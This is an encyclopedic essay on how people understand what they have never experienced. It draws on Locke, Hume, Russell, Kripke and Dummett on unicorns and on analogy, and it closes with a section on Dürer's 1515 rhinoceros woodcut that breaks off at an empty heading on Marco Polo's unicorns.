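# Understanding what one has never experienced: how wholes are grasped through known parts and analogies

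## What it means to understand something never experienced

People understand many things they have never come across. Someone who has seen horses and striped shirts but never a zebra can learn what a zebra is from one sentence saying that it is built like a horse and has black and white stripes all over. They can then follow a story about zebras, would probably recognize one at a zoo, and can guess that it eats grass. Philosophers working in epistemology, the study of knowledge, and psychologists who study concepts examine how this works, how far it goes, and whether direct experience (perceiving or living through the thing itself) adds something that no description can supply.

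The word "understand" covers at least four abilities. The least demanding is knowing what the words mean. The listener can use "zebra" correctly, can tell that "a zebra is a bird" is false, and can talk to people who have seen one without either side noticing a gap. Recognition requires more, since the listener has to pick out the animal when it appears and reject things that merely look like it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) uses the zebra as a running example and mentions the okapi, which has very similar stripes but is not a zebra. Someone who knows only that a zebra is a horse with stripes could well mistake an okapi for one.

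Inferential understanding is the ability to explain a thing and to predict facts about it that one was not told. A listener who has only heard about zebras can reason from horses and correctly infer that zebras graze, have hooves and bear foals. The same reasoning could also lead the listener to guess that people ride zebras, which they hardly ever do. The last kind of understanding is knowing how an experience feels to the one who has it, such as seeing a whole herd move or smelling one. This is a small part of understanding zebras, but it may be nearly all of understanding the taste of a fruit or the pain of a wound.

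A person can have one of these abilities in full and lack another, so each case below needs a separate judgment on each of the four. The philosopher David Bourget gives examples in *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding*. Tara, who is twelve, reads in a reliable book that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth. She believes it and can work out that the sun must be about 109 times as wide, but the size strikes her only when she finds a scale drawing of the two. She has learned no new fact, and her ability to draw inferences has hardly changed. Sue, a philosophy student, has the opposite problem. She can state the definition of a technical term but can't tell whether a tricky claim that uses it is true. After years of training, she sees the answer at once.

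Bourget thinks that in all such cases the person comes to have the relevant content in conscious experience, and he argues against the rival view that grasping something is just skill at drawing inferences from it. His unifying claim is harder to accept than the examples, and Bourget himself says that it is not obvious at first what changes in Sue's consciousness. But one can distinguish inferential understanding from knowing what something is like without settling that question. In Tara's case, the experience is of a drawing rather than the sun itself. Bourget remarks that a hallucination might have served her just as well, so at least some of what experience gives can come from a stand-in.

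### Experience as the source of the parts

The classic account of how people understand the unfamiliar is the empiricist one, in which experience supplies the materials of thought and the mind can only rework them. The English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Simple Ideas*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), built this account on a distinction between simple and complex ideas. A simple idea has no distinguishable parts. We feel the coldness and hardness of a piece of ice together, but they are two ideas, as distinct as the smell and whiteness of a lily. Simple ideas come only from the senses or from the mind's observation of its own workings, and the mind cannot invent new ones. Locke challenged doubters to imagine a taste they had never experienced.

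The mind can freely combine simple ideas into complex ones. In *Of Complex Ideas*, Locke gave the example of lead, the idea of which combines a dull whitish colour and certain degrees of weight, hardness, ductility and fusibility with the idea of a substance that has them. The mind can also combine ideas it has never received together, which is how it forms ideas of things nobody has seen.

From this, Locke concluded in *Of the Names of Simple Ideas* that nobody can define the name of a simple idea. To define a word is to convey its meaning through several other words that are not its synonyms, each of which stands for its own idea. Several ideas together can represent something that has several parts, but not something that has none, so a person who lacks a simple idea has to get it from the thing itself. Locke's example was the taste of pineapple. A speaker can compare it with tastes the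 listener knows, which brings the listener closer, but the result is still "very different from the true taste". A rainbow does have parts, and Locke thought that someone who knows all the colours would understand the word perfectly if told its shape, size and position and the order of the bands. The same description fails with a man born blind, because he lacks the ideas of the colours.

Locke strictly separated a sensation from its cause. He wrote that however exactly a person grasps the shape and motion of a sharp piece of steel, this gives them no idea of the pain it can cause. In present terms, they might have an excellent inferential understanding of wounds without knowing what it is like to have one. Locke also held that a person who lacks a simple idea can never learn what its name signifies, which ties the meaning of the word to the feeling. This claim is much stronger, and the steel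 example does not support it. Someone who has never felt pain could still learn when other people use the word, and use it correctly.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the doctrine its best-known form. He called sensations and feelings "impressions", and the fainter copies we use in thinking "ideas". His copy principle states that every simple idea derives from an earlier impression that it resembles. He limited the principle to simple ideas because complex ones need not match any earlier impression. In *Treatise of Human Nature, Book 1* (1739), he noted that he could imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavements and ruby walls, though he had never seen it, and that he had seen Paris but could not recall every street and house.

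Hume supported the copy principle with everyday observations. Impressions always seemed to come before ideas. To give a child the idea of scarlet or sweetness, for example, one presents something scarlet or sweet. He also said that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that belong to it. He challenged critics to produce a counterexample, then supplied one himself, a missing shade of blue that a person might imagine from its neighbours, which he dismissed as too unusual to matter. So Hume generalised the principle from experience, with one admitted exception, rather than proving it.

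In the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume reduced the creative power of the mind to "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" the materials supplied by the senses and experience. Compounding joins ideas, as with a golden mountain or a striped horse. Transposing puts familiar parts in new places. Hume's example of augmenting is the idea of God, which he thought people reach by increasing human goodness and wisdom without limit. Diminishing would give a horse small enough to fit in a teacup.

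Bertrand Russell later asked a similar question about what a person has in mind when making a judgement about somebody they never met. In *Knowledge By Acquaintance And Knowledge By Description* (1911), he used "acquaintance" for direct awareness of a thing. He held that we are acquainted with the colours we see and the noises we hear, and also with universals, such as yellow in general or the relation "before", but not with physical objects or other people's minds. We know those only by description, as whatever fits some phrase of the form "the so-and-so". For example, people who never met Bismarck may think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. Russell's principle was that any proposition we can understand "must be composed wholly of constituents with which we are acquainted", so Bismarck himself is not part of what they think. Their thought consists of concepts and some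 particular they have been aware of, usually testimony they have read or heard.

Russell's main reason for the principle was that nobody can judge or suppose anything without knowing what the judgement is about. He gave little further argument, and called the principle evident to anyone who understood it. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Knowledge of Things*, objects that awareness of an inner object requires mental representation just as thought about an outer one does. If so, the two sorts of knowledge have the same basic structure, though they may differ in their objects and in how secure they are.

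Russell's examples are useful even if McGinn is right. People know many facts about the man in the iron mask, a famous prisoner, without knowing who he was. The phrase "the longest-lived of men" must pick out somebody, but we can infer nothing about him beyond what the phrase states, so a description can single out one person and still provide almost no inferential understanding of him.

Rationalists denied that all thought starts from the senses. René Descartes, whose argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* summarises, observed that we understand the difference between a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 10,000, although our mental images of them are the same blur. He concluded that we have a pure intellect whose ideas resemble no sensation. Hume replied that the copy principle rules out such ideas and that the imagination can explain our thinking without them.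 In recent years, David Chalmers has defended the possibility of a thinker with no senses. Descartes was surely right that we can understand more than we can picture. Anyone who knows the rule for polygons can calculate that the angles of the thousand-sided figure add up to 179,640 degrees. But the example does not settle where the ideas of a side and of a number came from.

### Composition and analogy

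Locke and Hume said more about where the parts come from than about how a listener gets from parts to a whole. For language, the principle of compositionality gives a more exact account. It holds that the meaning of a complex expression is fixed by the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. The usual argument for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) traces to the logician Gottlob Frege, starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never heard before. Most readers will never have read that book thieves steal short books first because short books fit better in large coats, yet they understand the statement easily. A single new word, such as "lugubrious", stops them until somebody explains it. The explanation is that speakers know the words and the rules for combining them, and that this knowledge is enough to understand the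 result, as it would be if the words and their combination fix the meaning.

*Interpreting Images*, a chapter on how people understand new sentences and new pictures, illustrates this with a toy language that the philosopher Gareth Evans discussed. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One learner memorises what each sentence means. Another learns the twenty words and how they combine. Once both have finished, they give identical answers. But when they have learned just "Harry is sad" and "John is happy", only the second learner can understand "Harry is happy". If they then discover that they had the wrong meaning for "sad", the second learner corrects ten sentences at once.

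This argument to the best explanation has limits. Some philosophers reply that a listener could work out a sentence's meaning from facts about the words, and not only from what the words mean. A general ability to understand new sentences also leaves room for exceptions, most likely idioms. Nobody could work out from "pull" and "strings" that "pull strings" means to use one's influence. However, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people also talk of pulling legal strings, which suggests that the idiom's parts still contribute to its meaning.

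Compositionality also concerns expressions, whereas Locke and Hume were writing about ideas, and a single word can stand for a complex idea. Someone hearing "zebra" for the first time cannot work out its meaning from its parts, but a definition can convey it because the idea is complex. Compositionality explains how the listener understands the definition, but it cannot supply details the definition leaves out, such as whether the stripes run up and down or from nose to tail.

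In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines analogy as a likeness between systems of relations. The elements on the two sides may have nothing in common, as long as they stand in the same relations to each other. The familiar side is the base, and the unfamiliar side is the target. A person first has to think of a suitable base, then match each of its elements with whatever plays the same role in the target. Other facts about the base, if they connect with the shared relations, become guesses about the target, which the person has to check because they may be false. Gentner cites the philosopher Mary Hesse's comparison of sound with light, in which loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. The analogy is good only up to a point, because sound needs a medium such as air, and anyone who assumes the same of light will wrongly predict that it cannot cross empty space.

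Even the first step often fails, because people can't always use the right base even when they have it in memory. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which Trench and Minervino gave people a scenario with the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

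Shani separates composition from analogy by domain. Composition joins concepts within one domain, as horse and stripes make zebra, while analogy maps structure from one domain onto another. Shani's example of an analogy is that a horse is to a zebra as a dog is to a wolf, which fits the definition only loosely, since all four are mammals. The difference is clearer in the listener's resulting idea of a zebra, which includes the stripes but not the dog or the wolf. The dog and the wolf supply only a relation, that of a tame animal to a wild relative, from which the listener can infer that zebras are wild. Locke had similarly distinguished uniting several ideas into one from setting two ideas side by side to get an idea of their relation.

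### What can be missing

How well either method works depends on what the person's earlier experience left out. Sometimes they lack only the arrangement of parts they already know, like a listener who knows every colour but has never seen a rainbow, or one who knows horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. A few more words or a sketch will then supply most of what is missing.

Sometimes a person knows the parts of a whole but not how they affect each other. Hume's *Enquiry* has an example, which he used for a different purpose. Two smooth slabs of marble, laid one on the other, strongly resist being pulled straight apart but slide sideways easily. Hume thought that a person with no knowledge of physics would never discover this by inspecting the marble. Such a person knows the parts and their arrangement but still predicts the wrong thing. None of the four operations helps, because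 joining two ideas does not reveal what the two objects will do to each other. To predict that, the person must have seen this interaction, or one similar enough to support an analogy.

A missing sense leaves a larger gap because it removes a whole family of simple ideas. Locke supposed that if human beings had only four senses, they could no more conceive of the qualities belonging to the fifth than we can conceive of those belonging to a sixth or seventh. A blind man can still learn from words what a statue is, because touch has given him the idea of shape, though on Locke's view he cannot learn what a picture is in the same way.

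Finally, a person may have all the senses but never have had a particular feeling. Hume thought that a man of mild manners can form no idea of settled revenge or cruelty. He also wrote that when someone tells him that a person is in love, he easily understands what they mean and forms a "just conception" of the situation, without ever mistaking that conception for the passion. By his own principle, he could form this conception only if he had been in love himself, but he did not mention whether he had.

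## Unicorns and golden mountains

The unicorn is a purer test than the zebra because nobody has ever seen one. Someone who learns about zebras from a sentence relies on other people who have seen them, and can go to a zoo to check. Whatever anyone understands about unicorns comes from horses, horns, and what storytellers and painters have added.

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle used the example of a goat-stag, an imaginary animal that is part goat and part deer. He wrote that a person can know what the name means but not what a goat-stag is, because nobody knows the nature of something that does not exist. He was asking how much a definition can prove, and he thought it never proves that the thing defined exists. If someone defines a circle as a figure whose edge is everywhere the same distance from its centre, one can still ask why such a thing should exist.

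The remark belongs to a chapter in which Aristotle mainly raises difficulties, and he begins the next chapter by asking which of its conclusions are sound. But he keeps the idea behind the remark, repeating in that next chapter that knowing what a thing is means knowing the cause of its existence. Stags exist because earlier deer bred, and a biologist can explain a good deal about them from that history. Nothing ever produced goat-stags, so they have no such explanation. On this view, a person can know exactly what "goat-stag" means and still be unable to explain the animal, however much they learn about goats and deer.

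Hume was more interested in how people come by such ideas. In the *Enquiry*, he explained that when we think of a golden mountain, we join two consistent ideas, gold and mountain, that we already had. We can conceive of a virtuous horse because we know virtue from our own feelings and horses from sight. The New Jerusalem is a larger idea formed in the same way. Hume took the winged horses and fiery dragons of poems and romances as proof that the imagination can freely rearrange its ideas, and imagining a unicorn takes less rearranging than either, since it is a horse with a horn.

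How much a person understands after joining the ideas varies a lot. Someone who knows about gold can understand a great deal about a golden mountain. A cubic metre of gold weighs about 19 tonnes, roughly seven times as much as granite, and gold is soft, so a tall enough mountain of it would slump under its own weight. To work this out, a person has to know how soft things behave under weight, which they could have learned from wet sand or warm butter. Picturing a yellow mountain is not enough. The idea of a virtuous horse is much less definite. A horse can be gentle, but it is hard to say what honesty would be in an animal that cannot speak. Hume's account explains where both ideas come from, but not why one is so much more definite than the other.

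### Russell's analysis

Hume also left open what a sentence about a unicorn is about. "I met a unicorn" looks like "I met Jones", in which the name stands for a man. If the two sentences really had the same form, "a unicorn" would have to stand for something too. According to Russell, the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong accepted a similar conclusion. He argued that we can make true statements about the golden mountain and the round square, so these must have some sort of being, or the statements would be meaningless.

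Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, avoided this by arguing that a phrase such as "a man" has no meaning on its own and that only whole sentences containing it do. He started from "I met x", which is neither true nor false until something takes the place of x. "I met a man" then means that "I met x, and x is human" is not always false, or that there is at least one thing that is human and that I met.

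Russell applied the method to unicorns in *Descriptions*, a chapter of his *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919). "I met a unicorn" means that there is at least one thing that is a unicorn and that I met. Since nothing is a unicorn, the sentence is false, but every part of it contributes to its meaning. It contains the concept of a unicorn, and the words "a unicorn" do not name a further item "somewhere among the shades".

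He showed that this is true of real things as well as imaginary animals. Suppose a speaker says "I met a man" and the man was Jones. If the speaker had added "but it was not Jones", that would have been a lie but not a contradiction, so Jones cannot be part of what "I met a man" means. A foreigner who has never heard of Jones can also understand the sentence. The statement therefore does not contain the man even when he is real, so the lack of a real unicorn does not affect the meaning of "I met a unicorn".

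Phrases with "the" add the claim that there is only one such thing. "The author of *Waverley* was Scotch" makes three claims: at least one person wrote *Waverley*, at most one person did, and whoever wrote it was Scotch. Likewise, "the unicorn in the garden is white" means that there is at least one unicorn in the garden, that there is at most one, and that whatever is a unicorn there is white. The sentence is false because there is no unicorn in the garden. "The unicorn in the garden is not white" is ambiguous. If it means that there is one unicorn there and it is some other colour, it is also false. If it only denies the original sentence, it is true. Russell's own example was the present King of France, who is on neither the list of bald things nor the list of things that are not bald.

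Russell objected that some of Meinong's objects would break the law of contradiction. The round square, for example, would be both round and not round. He also thought that logic, which deals with the real world, "must no more admit a unicorn than zoology can". He rejected the claim that unicorns exist in heraldry, because heraldry contains only pictures and descriptions of them, not living animals.

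The analysis fits Russell's view that we understand a statement through constituents with which we are acquainted. A listener who has the concepts of a horse, a horn and the number one already has everything needed to understand the sentence. But Russell wrote that "I met a unicorn" is significant "if we know what it would be to be a unicorn", by which he meant knowing the definition. The American philosopher Saul Kripke denied that anyone knows what it would be to be a unicorn.

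### Kripke's objection

Most people would say that there are no unicorns but that there could have been. In the addenda to *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke argued that we cannot properly describe any imagined situation as one in which there would have been unicorns. Kripke, in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a talk he gave in 1973, filled in some of the steps. Together, the two texts give an argument with four premises:

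1. An animal's species depends on more than its appearance. An animal that looked exactly like a tiger but was a reptile inside would not be a tiger.
2. The unicorns of the myth are one particular species, as tigers are.
3. The myth includes the outward appearance of unicorns, but too little about their internal structure to single out one species.
4. No real animal lies behind the myth, so biologists cannot fill in the rest by examining specimens, as they can with tigers.

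Many possible species could have looked like the unicorns of the myth, some mammals, others reptiles or amphibians. Nothing makes one of these the unicorns rather than another, so we cannot say of any possible species that it would have been the unicorns.

Kripke also had a separate claim about evidence. Suppose archaeologists dig up the remains of horse-like animals that match the myth in every detail. Kripke held that this alone would not prove that there had been unicorns, because the people who made up the myth might never have come across these animals, and the match might be a coincidence. The archaeologists would also have to find a historical connection between the animals and the myth. He compared a real detective who happened to have done everything in the Sherlock Holmes stories, unknown to Conan Doyle. If such a man sued the author for libel and the judge accepted that the likeness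 was accidental, Kripke thought, the man would lose. (He later heard that English law might be kinder to him.)

This claim about evidence is the easier of the two to accept. Whether a story is about some animal depends on how the storytellers came to tell it, and a skeleton alone is no evidence about that. Kripke did allow that a matching species might count as unicorns, even if the match were accidental, had the storytellers completely described the animal's internal structure and perhaps also its place in the evolutionary tree, but no myth includes such a description.

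It is less clear how strong the claim about possibility is. Walters (2014), in *The Possibility of Unicorns and Modal Logic*, points out that Kripke hedged it, suggesting that perhaps we should say only that we cannot specify when there would have been unicorns, not that they are impossible. Kripke (2013), in *Reference and Existence*, his published 1973 lectures, took the weaker line that the possibility is ill-defined. A round square is different, because we know exactly what it would have to be and can therefore tell that there can't be one.

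The second of the four premises is the most doubtful. Kripke supported it by imagining a newly discovered fragment of the story in which dealers get high prices for animals that look just like unicorns, until somebody examines their insides. The fragment makes sense, so "unicorn" cannot simply mean any animal with that appearance. In a somewhat similar real case, European traders sold narwhal tusks as unicorn horn, and buyers worried about fakes.

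But a word can apply to more than one species and still not apply to fakes. The vultures of the Americas and those of Africa and Asia belong to different families that evolved their similar appearance separately, and people call them all vultures. If "unicorn" works the same way, an animal related to deer and one related to horses could both be real unicorns. The myth does not settle whether it does, and the people who created it had no reason to consider the question.

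The third premise is safer. Heraldic unicorns often have cloven hooves and a goat's beard, which would suggest a relative of goats or deer, but many possible species would fit that description.

### Is fitting the description enough?

Earle (2015), in *Two Notes on Saul Kripke's Reference and Existence*, calls Kripke's conclusion surprising for anyone with a more or less commonsense view of what makes a thing fall under a concept. The best-known defence of something close to common sense is Michael Dummett's *Could There Be Unicorns?* (1993), which argues that unicorns would exist if a species or genus looked like the animals in the pictures. If Kripke asks which possible species would have been the unicorns, Dummett can answer that any species with that appearance would have been, in the circumstances in which it existed.

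Walters works out an unwelcome consequence of this reply. In one possible world, the animals that look like unicorns belong with deer, among the even-toed hoofed mammals, and in another they belong with horses, among the odd-toed ones. Dummett counted both as unicorns, but he agreed with Kripke that a real species has its basic anatomy necessarily. In the world with deer-like unicorns, therefore, nothing could be a unicorn without being even-toed, so the world with horse-like unicorns is not possible relative to that world, though both are possible relative to ours.

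Philosophers usually assume a logic of possibility, S5, that rules out Dummett's example. In S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary (◊□P → □P). The example makes it possible that unicorns are necessarily even-toed. It follows that they are necessarily even-toed, so horse-like unicorns are impossible, which contradicts the example's other claim that they are possible.

Dummett accepted that the modal logic S5 must be rejected, and he gave up the principle that if one world is possible from a second, the second is possible from the first. Walters shows that the example doesn't require this, because it rules out only the combination of that principle with another, that whatever is possible from a possible world is itself possible. Walters thinks the latter is more natural to drop. Either way, a philosopher who wants unicorns to be possible on Dummett's terms has to revise a widely accepted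 logic.

A simpler way to defend the description is to hold that "unicorn" just means a horse-like animal with one horn on its forehead, whatever is inside it. Being even-toed is then not required to be a unicorn, even in a world where all unicorns are even-toed, and the logic doesn't have to change. But this definition also makes the dealers' fakes in Kripke's fragment real unicorns. Many people would probably accept that, at least for a creature they know mainly from pictures.

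Noonan (2021), in *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong*, argues that Kripke's conclusion does not depend on his wider theory, in which a name refers through a historical chain and does not abbreviate a description. If "unicorn" began in fiction, the storytellers only pretended to name a species, and a philosopher with any theory of names can agree that a pretended name does not pick anything out in other possible worlds. If instead people introduced the word in the mistaken belief that there was such an animal, the case resembles Noonan's invented example of a speaker who decides to call the man in the old house over the river "Tom Jones", when two men live there. Either of them might have lived there alone, and nobody can say which would then have been Tom Jones. Noonan thinks that it is unclear whether "unicorn" began as fiction or as a mistake, but that Kripke's conclusion holds in both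 cases. His argument still depends on the word being a name for a kind, real or pretended, so it gives no reason to accept the conclusion to someone who thinks that the word was only ever a description.

Kripke's view also makes it harder to explain the simple truth that there are no unicorns. Russell can explain it easily, since for him it means that "x is a unicorn" is false whatever x is. On Kripke's view, we only pretend that sentences about unicorns express something true or false, so it is puzzling how this one can be true. He suggested that we can reject every claim of a certain form without supposing that there is a definite claim to reject. He wrote that, whatever bandersnatches may be, there are certainly none in Dubuque. Readers of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" learn little about this beast except that it is "frumious" and best avoided. Kripke admitted, "I wish I knew exactly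 what to say", and Noonan remarks that his fuller solution has satisfied no one.

This dispute matters less than one might expect to the question of what people understand. Kripke and Dummett could agree about the anatomy of every animal in both imagined worlds and still disagree about whether to call them unicorns. A listener who can imagine the two worlds understands them equally well whether Kripke or Dummett is right. Kripke's argument also does not apply to Hume's other example, the golden mountain. "Golden mountain" is a description, not the name of a kind, and gold is a real substance that chemists have examined. We can therefore say exactly when there would have been a golden mountain, namely if there had been a mountain made of gold.

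### Ignorance and the absence of a fact

Someone who knows horses and horns, and has heard only that a unicorn is a horse with a horn on its forehead, can answer a fair number of questions about unicorns. The answers differ in what could confirm or correct them.

| Question | The listener's answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How many horns does it have? | One | The meaning of the word |
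| How would it fight? | By lowering its head and charging | Only a story or picture of one fighting |
| How do hunters catch it? | No idea | The medieval legend, in which it lays its head in a maiden's lap |
| What is the horn made of? | Bone with a hard sheath, judging by cattle | Nothing |
| How many chambers does its stomach have? | One, judging by horses | Nothing |

The answer to the question about hunters is in the legend, but the listener has not read it. Many such questions have answers in the story. Kripke's examples are that the dagger Macbeth sees is probably not real in the play, while the ghost of Hamlet's father probably is real in his. The question about the stomach is different, because no storyteller settled it and there is no animal to dissect. A listener who compares unicorns with deer will say it has four chambers, one who compares them with horses will say one, and neither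 is mistaken. The material of the horn is just as open, since cattle horn has a core of bone, rhinoceros horn has none, and a narwhal's tusk is a tooth.

A gap in someone's understanding is ignorance when some fact settles the question, even if nobody will ever find it. Russell pointed out that the thoughts and feelings Napoleon has aroused in writers and readers don't include the man himself, whereas those aroused by Hamlet are all there is to Hamlet. We will probably never know what Napoleon ate for breakfast on his tenth birthday, but he either ate something or went without. If Shakespeare neither wrote nor implied what Hamlet ate on his, there is no answer for us to be ignorant of.

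This holds whether Kripke or Dummett is right. On Kripke's view, there is no species whose stomach we could be asking about. On Dummett's, some possible unicorns have one stomach chamber and others have four, and there are no actual unicorns to examine. Either way, more research into horses would not settle how many chambers a unicorn's stomach has.

People cannot always tell whether a detail they lack is undiscovered or doesn't exist. Nineteenth-century astronomers who believed in Vulcan, a planet closer to the sun than Mercury, supposed that they had yet to measure its exact size, but there was no such planet and so no size to measure. Noonan borrows another case from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The people of an imaginary country often see in the distance what looks like a large, black, timid animal similar to a tiger, and they call it the bliger. Close up, each bliger turns out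 to be six animals, with four monkey-like creatures as the legs, a kind of sloth as the torso and an owl as the head. Until they learned this, the people would have thought that a bliger's diet was something they could find out. Medieval readers who believed in unicorns were in the same position about the horn.

We might instead discover that the word "unicorn" goes back to a real animal, such as the rhinoceros that Marco Polo took for a unicorn. Kripke allowed that we could then say either that unicorns existed all along and people had false beliefs about them, or that a mythical animal grew out of a real one, as Santa Claus grew out of Saint Nicholas. If unicorns were rhinoceroses, the question about the horn has an answer after all, because rhinoceros horn is made of keratin, like hooves and fingernails.

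### How well people understand unicorns

People know the meaning of "unicorn" about as well as they know the meaning of "zebra". They can follow a story about unicorns, correct someone who thinks that unicorns have two horns, and say truly that there are none. They can also say truly that there are no bandersnatches, but they could not draw one, because they don't know it as a combination of familiar parts, as they do a unicorn.

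A child can easily tell a picture of a unicorn from one of a winged horse or a rhinoceros. Whether anyone could recognize a live unicorn depends on what the word "unicorn" means, which is disputed. If an animal only has to fit the description, anyone could recognize one, but if Kripke is right, nobody could do so by looking, because an animal's appearance would not be enough to make it a unicorn.

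Inferential understanding of unicorns is only moderate. The listener can predict a good deal, but any prediction that goes beyond the description and the stories is an analogy with horses that nobody can ever check. A wrong guess about zebras, such as that people ride them, can eventually be corrected by observing zebras. The listener can explain very little about unicorns, as there is no account of how the horn evolved or what it is for. This is roughly what Aristotle's remark about the goat-stag would lead us to expect.

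People can work out what it is like to see a unicorn because its whole appearance consists of things they have seen. A white horse with a well-made false horn would look just the same, so seeing one would teach a person as much about a unicorn's appearance as seeing a real unicorn would. The disguise alone would not produce the shock of believing that the animal was real, but a skilful hoaxer could produce it by convincing the viewer.

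## Dürer's rhinoceros: a real animal pieced together from reports

Someone who forms an idea of a rhinoceros from reports can later check it against a real one, which isn't possible with a guess about a unicorn's stomach. The best-known case is a woodcut that the German artist Albrecht Dürer made in Nuremberg in 1515. Dürer never saw the animal, which was in Lisbon. The Sultan of Gujarat had given it to the governor of Portuguese India, who sent it to King Manuel I. It was the first living rhinoceros in Europe since Roman times. Within a year it drowned off the coast of Italy, on its way to the Pope.

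According to many accounts, Dürer worked from a letter and a sketch by Valentim Fernandes, a printer in Lisbon. *The Other Rhinoceroses That Dürer Did Not Know* (Belles 2025) argues that the two reached Nuremberg separately. The letter survives in an Italian translation. It does not mention a sketch, and most of its information about rhinoceroses comes from ancient writers such as Pliny. The sketch is lost, but it probably came with its own text, which Dürer copied under his preparatory drawing. This note, printed in full in the Rhino Resource Center's *Durer 1515 drawing of Lisbon Rhino*, mentions "our King of Portugal", which would be an odd phrase for Dürer, who lived in Nuremberg, to have written himself. It describes an animal the colour of a toad, covered in thick scales and as large as an elephant but lower, with a strong, sharp horn on its nose.

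Dürer had an outline sketch by somebody who had seen the animal and a few comparisons with creatures he knew. He probably had to work out for himself what the skin looked like up close and what any unclear marks in the sketch meant.

### The print and the animal

Museums disagree about how accurate Dürer's rhinoceros is. The Royal Collection Trust's *A rhinoceros 1515* calls his depiction "surprisingly accurate", whereas *The Legacy of Dürer's Rhinoceros* (Sullivan, 2023), written for the Natural History Museum in London, calls it "not particularly accurate". Both are partly right, because Dürer drew the animal's proportions much more accurately than its surface.

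Belles measured five proportions in fifteen sixteenth-century pictures and in images of ten old male Indian rhinoceroses. The real animals' bodies were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as their height at the shoulder. The ratio is 1.1 in Dürer's drawing and 1.0 in the woodcut, so his rhinoceros is too short for its height. Perhaps he had to fit it onto the block, since its horn touches one border and its rump the other. The head is almost exactly right, at 1.4 times as long as it is wide.

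| Feature | Dürer's woodcut | Indian rhinoceros | Likely source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main horn | One, near the end of the nose | The same | None |
| Feet | Three hooves on each | The same | None |
| Skin of the body | Hard plates, with what look like rivets | Thick skin in deep folds | Armour or a tortoise's shell |
| Skin of the legs | Scales | Wart-like bumps | A tortoise or other reptile |
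| Between the shoulders | A small twisted horn | No horn, but sometimes hard growths | A unicorn or a two-horned rhinoceros |
| Ribs | Strongly marked and fanned out | Hardly visible | Perhaps the lost sketch |
| Hindquarters | A saw-toothed ridge | No such ridge | Unclear |

The armour in Dürer's print partly matches the real animal. An Indian rhinoceros has heavy folds of skin at the neck, shoulder and rump, and Dürer put his plates in the right places, drawing the folds as their edges. He was designing armour at about that time, so the comparison would have come easily to him. The thick black lines of a woodcut also make any surface look more like metal. Sullivan thinks the rhinoceros probably wore protective gear in Lisbon, where King Manuel tried to make it fight an elephant. Belles knows of no document that supports this theory and thinks the folds are enough to explain the print.

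The scales may come from a tortoise. The text above the woodcut mentions a speckled tortoise where the earlier note had a toad, as the German text in the National Gallery of Art's *Horns, Scales, and Armor* shows. The German word for tortoise literally means "shield-toad", so the writer in Lisbon may have meant a tortoise all along. He was comparing only the colour, but a tortoise also has a hard shell and scaly legs, which is roughly how Dürer covered the rhinoceros. Gentner's account of analogy would predict this kind of mistake, since Dürer could not check what he carried over from the tortoise. The note was also partly responsible, because it described a thick covering with a word that can mean either shells or scales.

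One theory is that the extra horn was a skin growth. Rhinoceroses can develop hard, conical growths, usually after a wound, and the biologist Heini Hediger described a rhinoceros at the San Francisco Zoo with one just where Dürer drew his horn. Others think Dürer had learned from Roman authors or coins that rhinoceroses have two horns, which is true of African rhinoceroses, although both their horns are on the nose. Belles prefers the first theory because a rough drawing in the Vatican, which may derive from the same lost sketch, has a prominent lump at that spot. Hans Burgkmair, an Augsburg artist who made his own rhinoceros woodcut in 1515, put a mane there instead. If Belles is right, Dürer and Burgkmair each turned a lump they could not interpret into something they knew from other animals.

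Dürer's text about the animal's behaviour has the same weakness. It repeats Pliny's claim that the rhinoceros sharpens its horn on stones and rips open the elephant's belly. Nobody in Lisbon saw this happen, because the elephant broke through a barred window and fled. King Manuel took the elephant's flight as confirmation of Pliny. Indian rhinoceroses actually fight mainly with their long lower teeth, which nobody would guess from looking at the horn.

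Seeing the animal did not necessarily lead to a better drawing. The miniature painter António de Holanda worked in Portugal and probably saw it in person. He left out the extra horn and the ribs, but he made the legs far too short. In real rhinoceroses, the height at the shoulder is about 2.3 times the length of the foreleg. This ratio is 2.8 in Dürer's woodcut and about 4 in Holanda's pictures, although his pictures are very small.

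### The standard rhinoceros

Dürer's print probably sold 4,000 to 5,000 copies in his lifetime. The Swiss physician Conrad Gessner copied it in his *History of Animals* (1551), and other naturalists followed him. When Edward Topsell adapted Gessner's book for English readers in 1607, he offered the picture as proof that rhinoceroses existed, claiming that Gessner had taken it from the living animal in Lisbon. Kovesi (2025), in *Marco Polo's Rhinoceros*, notes that Topsell also wrote that hunters caught rhinoceroses with the help of virgins, a method he took from stories about unicorns.

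People saw real rhinoceroses in Madrid from about 1579 and in London from 1685, and artists drew them accurately, but publishers went on copying Dürer. This changed in the mid-eighteenth century, when a rhinoceros called Clara toured Europe for 17 years. Jean-Baptiste Oudry drew her, and the French naturalist Buffon included the drawing in his *Histoire naturelle*, which appeared from 1749 onwards. Belles credits that book with driving Dürer's image out of natural history. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Life of a Dead Rhinoceros* (2022) says the image prevailed for almost three hundred years, which is slightly too long if Buffon's book displaced it.

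The print also affected how Europeans understood other rhinoceroses. Rookmaaker's *Review of the European perception of the African rhinoceros* describes how, when reports of African rhinoceroses arrived in the seventeenth century, people took the African animals to be the same kind, although they had smooth skin and two horns on the nose. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus named a two-horned species, but he based it on an Indian skull to which a trader had added a second horn. In 1780, the anatomist Petrus Camper finally showed from the animals' anatomy that there were two species.

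### Marco Polo's unicorns

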